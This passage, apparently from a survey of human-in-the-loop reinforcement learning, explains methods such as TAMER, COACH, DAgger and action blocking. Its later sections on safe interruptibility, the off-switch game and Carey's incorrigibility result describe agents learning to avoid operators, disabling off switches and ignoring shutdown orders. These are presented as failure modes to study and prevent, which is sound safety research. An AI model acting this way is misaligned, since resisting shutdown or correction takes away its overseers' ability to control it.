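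A learner that always chooses the action that looks best usually explores too little. Here the trainer makes it explore, because each negative button press lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action looks better. This fails if the trainer does not know about the best action.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In Tetris, trainers had time to judge each falling piece, and the agents played decently within three games. Knox and Stone's instructions for trainers without a computing background allow about ten minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents to drive an underpowered car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. In both tasks, the TAMER agents did far better in the early episodes than agents that learned from the task's own reward, but many of the latter overtook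 them with longer training.

### Why TAMER does not look ahead

Unlike a Q-learner, TAMER uses only the approval for the next action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer has already thought about the future. Someone who approves of a Tetris move does so because it will help clear rows later, so the agent does not need to work out the consequences again.

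People's generosity provides another reason. Take the three-state world again, where the agent goes from A to B, and from B either back to A or on to the goal G, where the task ends. This time the only reward comes from a trainer, who gives 1 for each step towards the goal and -0.5 for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts at A and goes straight to the goal collects $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. An agent that moves between A and B for ever collects

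$$\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{0.55}{0.19} \approx 2.89$$

The praise stops when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent gets more reward if it never reaches it. The table shows how the choice at B depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from going back and circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

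The agent starts to prefer circling at a discount factor of about 0.82. A trainer could prevent this by making the penalty for a step back as large as the reward for a step forward, as a potential-based bonus roughly does. At a discount factor of 0.9, circling from A would then be worth only 0.53. But few people balance rewards and penalties this way, and Sophie's teachers gave more than two positive rewards for each negative one.

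*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies often found such loops when agents treated human feedback as reward. However, researchers had some success with this approach, for example in training the controller of a prosthetic arm. Knox and Stone also later built an agent that planned ahead using the approval it had learned to predict, but the agent needed a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of the task.

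An agent that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to go in circles, but its trainer has more work to do. Unlike a reward in Q-learning, approval of the last step doesn't raise the agent's estimate of earlier steps unless they have similar features, so the trainer has to judge the earlier steps too.

### Adding the task's reward back

Human feedback is informative but flawed, and task reward is accurate but sparse. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tried to get the fast start of one and the final performance of the other. They took the approval models from two finished TAMER sessions in Mountain Car and passed them to an agent that learned from task reward, using a relative of Q-learning called SARSA(λ). They tested eight ways of doing so, including these:

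- Add the predicted approval to the task's reward.
- Add it to the agent's value estimates.
- Use it as the agent's initial value estimates.
- Add it to the estimates only when the agent picks an action, and leave it out when the agent learns.
- Let the TAMER model pick the action with a certain probability, and otherwise let the agent pick.
- Turn it into a potential by taking the highest predicted approval in each state.

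In several of these methods, the trainer's influence shrinks by 2% after each episode. About 36% remains after 50 episodes, and less than 2% after 200. A trainer's error can therefore slow the agent down at first but cannot mislead it permanently. Using a potential gives similar protection, by the shaping theorem, but loses the trainer's opinion of each action.

Some of the eight methods did not help. With the successful ones, the agent collected more total reward during training, or performed better at the end, than both a TAMER agent and the same learner without human help.

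Later researchers tried to extend the theorem's guarantee to any form of human feedback. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a value function from the feedback while the agent trains and using it as the potential, which they claimed left the best policy unchanged. According to Bahrpeyma, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 and 2022 that the method can change the best policy, and that much of its benefit disappeared once they corrected the error. Their alternative doesn't alter the reward. It applies the advice directly to the choice of action and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero, much like the fourth method in the list above.

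### The press as evidence that an action is right

In all these methods the size of the feedback matters. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith and colleagues (2013) treated each press only as evidence about whether an action is right, as if the trainer were a fallible witness. Their method, Advise, assumes that each press is correct with probability $C$. For every action it counts the positive presses minus the negative ones, $\Delta(s,a)$. If each state has one best action and all actions are equally likely to be best beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

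$$P_H(a \mid s) \propto \left( \frac{C}{1-C} \right)^{\Delta(s,a)}$$

The agent meanwhile learns from task reward in the usual way and has a policy of its own. Advise multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{agent}}(a \mid s) \, P_H(a \mid s)$$

The warehouse cart turned left at the junction with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.7 and waited otherwise. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time, so $C/(1-C)$ is 4. A positive press for turning left multiplies the odds of that action by 4, from 0.25 to 1, so the cart now turns left half the time. After three presses, the probability is 0.94. If the supervisor presses at random, $C$ is 0.5 and the presses have no effect.

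An agent gains nothing by circling under Advise, because it cannot collect praise as reward. The method's weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the left aisle is shorter will make the same mistake on every trip, and Advise will count each press as new evidence. A related method, SABL, also learns from silence. It estimates how often a particular trainer comments on good and bad actions, so it can treat silence from someone who usually scolds as mild approval.

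### The press as a comparison with usual behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without crossing green ones. They told participants recruited online that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them and a good dog took the best route. Participants rated every step on a scale from -50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

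In fact, the dog followed a script. It walked its usual route twice, then took the detour on the third walk regardless of its record, so the first step of that walk was the same for everyone.

| The dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

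$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage is the return from an action minus the expected return of the agent's current policy. For the cart, turning left always has a return of 7.29. If the cart currently waits at the junction forever, its expected return is 0 and the advantage of turning left is 7.29. If it already turns right every time, its expected return is 8.10 and the advantage of turning left is -0.81. A trainer who bases feedback on the advantage can therefore praise a left turn early in training and scold the cart for it later without being inconsistent.

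The advantage also explains why trainers stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. As the cart learns to turn right every time, its expected return approaches 8.10 and the advantage of turning right approaches 0, so turning right no longer earns praise.

The advantage does not fully explain the participants' feedback. When an alright dog took the detour for the third time, it was repeating its usual behavior, so the advantage of its step was 0. Participants still punished it. They seem to have compared its route with the ideal one as well as with its past behavior.

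### COACH

If feedback is already an advantage, the agent can use it to adjust its policy directly, without first learning a reward or a value function. This is the idea of COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built. In an actor-critic method, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy and $f$ for the feedback. After each press,

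$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, f \, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in this direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. If the feedback equals the advantage, each update on average moves the policy towards higher return, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The trainer does not need to know the policy exactly but must form an impression of it by watching the agent.

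The table compares what the three methods do when the supervisor gives a positive press of 1 each time the cart turns left. In this example, TAMER's predictions start at 0, $C$ is 0.8, and COACH has a learning rate of 0.5 and a standard policy with one adjustable number per action.

| Method | What a positive press changes | Probability of left after one press | After three presses |
|---|---|---|---|
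| TAMER | Predicted approval of turning left | 1 | 1 |
| Policy shaping | Evidence that left is the right action | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| COACH | The policy's preference for left | 0.34 | 0.58 |

For use on robots, MacGlashan and colleagues added eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent steps, and a fixed allowance for human reaction time. Clouse and Utgoff had used such traces in 1992. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a variant with traces also converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

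They tested the result on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of 1, -1 or 4. Feedback of 1 or -1 mainly affected the last second or so of behaviour. Feedback of 4 used a trace that takes nearly four minutes to fade by half, so it could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

The robot learned each of five behaviours in less than two minutes. To teach it to go to a cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the whole approach a reward of 4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

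TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer used many quick presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with one press, and it drove forward.

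TAMER treats the value of a press as the correct value for its predicted approval. If the model predicts an approval of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward, a single press of 1 for staying is 4 less than predicted. A learning rate of 0.6 then lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, which is below the prediction for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes the action more likely.

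This comparison is more a demonstration than a fair test, because the only trainer was one of COACH's developers and taught in the style it was designed for. Both methods have since moved to deep neural networks. Deep TAMER (2018) learned tasks from raw pixels in short feedback sessions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH. In the deep version of COACH, an allowance of one time step for delayed feedback, just over a second, suited the trainers better than the 0.2 seconds that worked on the TurtleBot.

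### Feedback as an advantage, and how people choose what to teach

Bahrpeyma's framework of August 2026 also treats human feedback as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, because trainers judge improvement over current behaviour. It classes TAMER as replacing the task's reward, and policy shaping and COACH as acting on the policy or its updates without changing the reward. None of the three methods adds a bonus to the task's reward, so the shaping theorem's guarantee does not cover them. COACH's convergence result concerns its own objective and does not guarantee the best policy for a separate task reward. Bahrpeyma suggests that other signals that depend on a learner's current ability, such as novelty bonuses, may also be closer to advantages. Whether agents become unstable when they treat such signals as rewards is an open question.

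The notation for the fourth paradigm in the SHARPIE division, $R \to R_H$, fits Cobot and Sophie well. It fits policy shaping and COACH less well, because the person presses the same button but no reward changes. The paradigm groups these methods because the person judges the agent in all of them, but they differ in where the judgement enters the learning program.

The virtual dog experiment suggested that people judge by both relative and absolute standards. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) found both in people's descriptions of how they would teach. The 34 participants watched videos of two learning robots, one cleaning a room full of vases and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After the early, middle and late stages of each, they wrote down how they would help, giving 204 answers in total. In some answers they compared the robot with its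 earlier attempts ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), and in others with what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box").

Besides judging the robot, Hilpert and colleagues' participants proposed corrections, demonstrations and facts about the room. Some acted as engineers and proposed a better sensor, or as designers and proposed removing some of the vases. Others chose to do nothing, because they thought the robot should work the task out alone or had already mastered it. Silence can therefore have opposite meanings, which a program that receives only button presses cannot distinguish. However, these participants never taught a robot that responded, and the people who taught Sophie changed their methods once they saw how Sophie learned.

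A correction such as "more to the left" contains more information than a button press and is easier for the teacher to give than a demonstration. Researchers call this relative feedback, though here it is relative to the last action, not to the agent's usual behaviour. An earlier algorithm that uses it is also called COACH. According to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), the person gives the direction of each correction, and the algorithm sets its size using a model of the person's past feedback.

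Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, trained a neural network $\phi$ to predict these corrections, so that it could take over from the teacher in new situations. When the agent proposes an action, the network adjusts it repeatedly,

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

until the changes become very small or it reaches a set limit. Schiavi and colleagues let the network adjust the agent's actions in every second episode of early training, while the agent continued to learn from task reward. In a simulated game of billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third, and good-or-bad feedback needed five times as many labels for the same gain. For a four-legged robot that had to find its way to a goal, the difference was almost tenfold, though 50 to 100 demonstrated actions were enough there. These counts come from simulated teachers, which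 do not get tired, praise too much or change their minds. Schiavi and colleagues used human feedback only in a final test, in which they trained a navigation policy and ran it on a real robot.

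## 2011 to 2019: people who choose, correct and block actions

Grading an action with a button press does not show the agent a better one. A person can demonstrate better actions by doing the task while a program records each state and the person's action. The simplest way to learn from such a recording is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to give the person's action for each recorded state. This method needs no reward, but a policy that matches the recording closely can still fail once it takes control.

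### Why copying a recording fails

Good teachers rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. For example, a careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so a recording of the drive rarely shows the car near the edge of the road. If a learner trained on that recording steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge, where it has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

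Suppose a learner picks the wrong action in 1% of the states its teacher visits, and the task lasts 100 steps. If the learner recovers at once from every mistake, it takes one bad step on average. If it never recovers, the probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and summing this over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 bad steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a cloned policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can have a total loss up to $T^2\varepsilon$ higher than the teacher's over $T$ steps. The table compares this general limit with the two cases above for an error rate of 1%.

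| Steps in the task | Limit for cloning, $T^2\varepsilon$ | Learner that never recovers | Learner that recovers at once, $T\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 400 | 114 | 2 |

At 100 steps the limit equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. Longer recordings do not help if they show more of the same states. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps they recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover.

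### DAgger

Their solution, which they presented at a conference in 2011, was to have the teacher label the states that the learner gets itself into. The method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher does the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner and the teacher share control of the next run. At each step, the system executes the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise.
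3. For every state in that run, the teacher gives the action they would take, whoever was in control.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the program keeps the policy that performs best in a test.

The mixing probability $\beta_i$ usually starts at 1 and shrinks each round, for example by half. This keeps early policies, which make many mistakes, from filling the data with states that a better policy never visits. The guarantee requires only that the average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds approaches zero. In the simplest version, the learner has full control from the second round on.

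The guarantee depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits itself, its total cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$ higher than the teacher's. To see why, suppose the learner controls the first ten steps of one run and the first eleven of another, and the teacher controls the rest. The runs differ only in who chooses the eleventh action. The learner chooses wrongly with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, which adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Replacing the teacher with the learner for the whole run takes $T$ such changes. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u$ is 1, and 5 if $u$ is 5.

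Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy that meets this limit, apart from a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The proof assumes that some policy of the chosen type can fit all the collected data well. The guarantee helps only if the teacher can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left, and the limit again grows with $T^2$.

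In the kart game, the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well in advance, so its recordings never showed how to get away from an obstacle at close range. DAgger's runs included such situations, and its policies learned to get free. Halving $\beta_i$ each round gave a slightly higher average distance than handing over control at once (3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long).

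### Letting the person decide when to take over

A planning program can label any state, but a human teacher has trouble steering a car that may not respond. When the learner has full control, the person's steering has no effect. When a coin toss decides who has control, the car responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls. People then overcorrect, and the learning program records the overcorrections as examples to copy.

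*HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore gave the person control of the switch. The learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the training data. In the notation for overrides, the person sets the gate $g$, which DAgger sets by a coin toss.

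Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to identify situations the learner could not handle. They trained several neural networks on the same data and measured how much their outputs disagreed, which they called the learner's doubt. The program recorded the doubt each time the person took over, and the average over the last quarter of the takeovers served as a danger threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states with doubt above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often.

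The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the policies began with 10,000 recorded actions and then received up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the person's share of control fell. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this was too little driving to establish a difference, and that HG-DAgger suits only tasks in which a person can spot danger and react in time.

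### Blocking actions

A person can also stop a bad action without demonstrating a good one. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) placed a program between the agent and its environment. A person can use the program to change the agent's states, actions or rewards without knowing how the agent learns. If the person rejects an action the agent proposes, the program blocks it, keeps the agent in the same state and gives it a penalty. In a grid with lava pits, for example, an agent that tries to step into the lava stays where it is and receives a reward of -200 or less. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened, so the block and the penalty appear to be part of the environment.

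A person might remove the best action by blocking too many, or let a terrible one through by blocking too few. Abel and colleagues showed how to limit both risks when the person has only rough estimates of value. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose the person's estimate $Q_H(s,a)$ is never off by more than $\beta$ (unrelated to DAgger's mixing probability). The person blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state.

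The best action $a^*$ always remains available. Its estimate is at least $Q^*(s,a^*) - \beta$. No other action has a higher true value, so no estimate in that state is above $Q^*(s,a^*) + \beta$. The estimate for $a^*$ is therefore at most $2\beta$ below the highest one.

Any other action $a$ that survives has an estimate at most $2\beta$ below the highest, and so at most $2\beta$ below the estimate for $a^*$. This gives

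$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_H(s,a) - \beta \;\ge\; Q_H(s,a^*) - 3\beta \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a^*) - 4\beta$$

No permitted action is worse than the best by more than $4\beta$.

For the warehouse cart, turning right at the junction was worth 0.81 more than turning left. A supervisor whose estimates are within 0.2 of the truth will always block the left turn, because 0.81 is more than four times 0.2. If the estimates can be off by 0.3, the supervisor may allow the left turn but will still never block the right turn.

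Abel and colleagues state the limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers one action at a time, and small losses can add up over many steps. An agent that loses $4\beta$ at every step can lose as much as $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $40\beta$ at a discount factor of 0.9.

Their experiments used a program in place of a person. In Catcher, a simple video game similar to Pong, the program blocked any action that would take the paddle over a speed limit. An agent without this blocking played almost as well after 400,000 actions, but its total reward over that time was about five times worse. In a taxi simulation, the program stopped the taxi from dropping passengers in the wrong place, which left far fewer situations to explore and sped up learning.

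### Four and a half hours of blocking

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe if a person watched it and blocked its actions when necessary. The paper defines a catastrophe as any outcome the person watching considers unacceptable even at the start of training. An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot avoid every catastrophe, because it has to try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

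"Trial without Error" used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. A person could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Without human intervention, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

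The experiment had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, Saunders or Sastry watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, they replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
2. The program paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set it to block whenever in doubt, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block.
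3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. The Blocker was less reliable there because the dangers took more varied forms. In Pong, the Blocker also worked for agents other than the one it was trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

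For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in a game, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

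In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. Once the agent stays out of the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties, and the updates that improve the rest of its play gradually overwrite what it learned about the zone. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. Catastrophic attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game when the researchers stopped all learning, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. Even a large enough penalty can therefore fail, because the agent has to keep repeating the mistake to remember it, whereas blocking does not depend on the agent's memory.

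The drawback is the amount of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as the time a person needs per frame, multiplied by the number of frames that pass for each attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this came to

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The total was low because the untrained agent headed for the forbidden zone so often. An agent that already avoided it most of the time would attempt a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They suggest using agents that look for dangers early in training, and programs that call a person only when the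 agent nears an unfamiliar situation. Such a program would have to recognise every new danger, which is much the same problem as building a perfect Blocker.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

Abel's and Saunders's agents received a penalty with each block because the blocked action was a mistake. But an operator may stop an agent for reasons outside its task, and then the agent should learn nothing from the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If half its attempts to fetch a box earn nothing, fetching is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. An agent with more options might learn to disable the shutdown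 button.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever do so again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy and not as an event in its environment. Whether this is enough depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and a related method, Sarsa, both correct their estimates towards a target:

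$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes there, including one that an operator forces on it.

Suppose an operator holds the warehouse cart at the entrance to the right aisle with probability 0.6 at each step it is there. Under Sarsa, the value of turning right then falls from 8.10 to about 7.04. This is less than the 7.29 for turning left, so the cart learns to avoid the operator. Under Q-learning, the value of turning right stays at 8.10, so the cart keeps turning right even though it loses time at the entrance.

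Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. They showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also proved a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring. An agent that is always stopped at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond it, so early in training some presses of the button must have no effect. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes each press work with probability $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With $c = 1$, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but lets the agent explore past it less often. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends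 to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as COACH does. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to groups of agents that people can interrupt individually.

*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them or switch them off. Safe interruptibility covers what an agent learns from past interruptions. But an agent that can plan might resist an interruption it has never experienced, because it can work out that it will achieve nothing once it is off.

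### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. Their game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is not sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- act at once, which bypasses the switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
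- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its action being worth +10 to the person and probability 0.4 to its being worth -20. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for the person to decide, a person who knows whether the action is good will allow it when it is and press the switch when it isn't, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average, the most of the three options.

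Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general when the person always decides correctly. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot information without any penalty, and such information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average.

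Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

This is above 0 only if $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. At $e = 0.5$ the person might as well toss a coin, and waiting is worth -1, halfway between acting and switching off. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer errors it will accept:

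| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | -2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never strictly best |

A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to accept correction from anyone who might be wrong. Refusing correction is sometimes desirable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

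They also studied people whose errors are rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of its action is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $U$ is its true value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the true value. The second part is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random.

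Making a robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because it could not tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the original game as unrealistic for assuming that the robot's belief follows a normal distribution and that people make errors in a particular pattern. It solved the game for any belief and any kind of irrationality, and the robot's uncertainty still had to be balanced against the person's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result in a version where the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. The robot never disables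 the switch if the person is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also identified a problem with their own game, in which the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot that could find out the truth another way might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example above, waiting is worth 4.6 if the person errs 10% of the time, but a robot that learned the truth elsewhere could get the full 6. The robot's deference therefore depends on the person knowing something that the robot cannot find out more reliably by itself, which becomes less likely as robots get better at predicting what people want.

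*The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that a robot can serve a person better by working out the preferences behind imperfect orders than by following the orders literally. This supports disobedience only if the robot has worked out those preferences correctly.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error can make a robot ignore a person's orders. In one of his games, a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of robots, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Such a robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, as the off-switch game requires, but it prefers the risky path in either case. No order from the person can change its choice,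 including an order to shut down. In 5% of games, the robot has this error and the risky path is really worth -50. The average loss from these games is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain, since the best outcome is worth only 2.

The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the true answer is among those the robot considers possible. Carey's point is that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and that is when the assumption is likely to fail. He considered several repairs:

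- **Build in obedience to the switch.** The person can then order the safe path and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This gives an average of 0.9. It fails if the robot finds a route on which nobody can reach the switch.
- **Give the robot a large reward for shutting down.** A robot without the error will then shut itself down too, and do nothing useful.
- **Pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing.** The outcome then depends on trifles. If avoiding the switch costs the robot slightly more than it gains, it stays correctable, and if avoiding the switch brings a slight gain, it does not.

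Milli and colleagues had proposed that the robot follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replied that a robot protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind. He recommended making obedience depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on all the robot's beliefs. *The Veto Variable* credits Christiano with a different approach, which rewards deference during training and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope of producing a stable disposition to accept correction. This approach does not require a correct model of human preferences, but the disposition must carry over to situations outside the training.

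The machines that people override today normally have Carey's built-in switch. The person holds a joystick that the robot cannot disconnect, and the practical question is how much the robot can learn each time the person uses it.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

HG-DAgger learns from what the person does during a takeover and discards what the learner was about to do. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, use both. Their method, PVP4Real, has no task reward. When the person takes over, the program moves its value estimate for the person's action towards +1 and its estimate for the robot's rejected action towards -1. It then spreads these values to other states with the Q-learning rule, leaving out the reward:

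$$Q(s,a) \;\approx\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The policy learns to choose actions with high values and to imitate the person. Since the rule uses the best action in the next state, a step does not lose value merely because it leads to a takeover. Only the action the person rejected counts against the robot.

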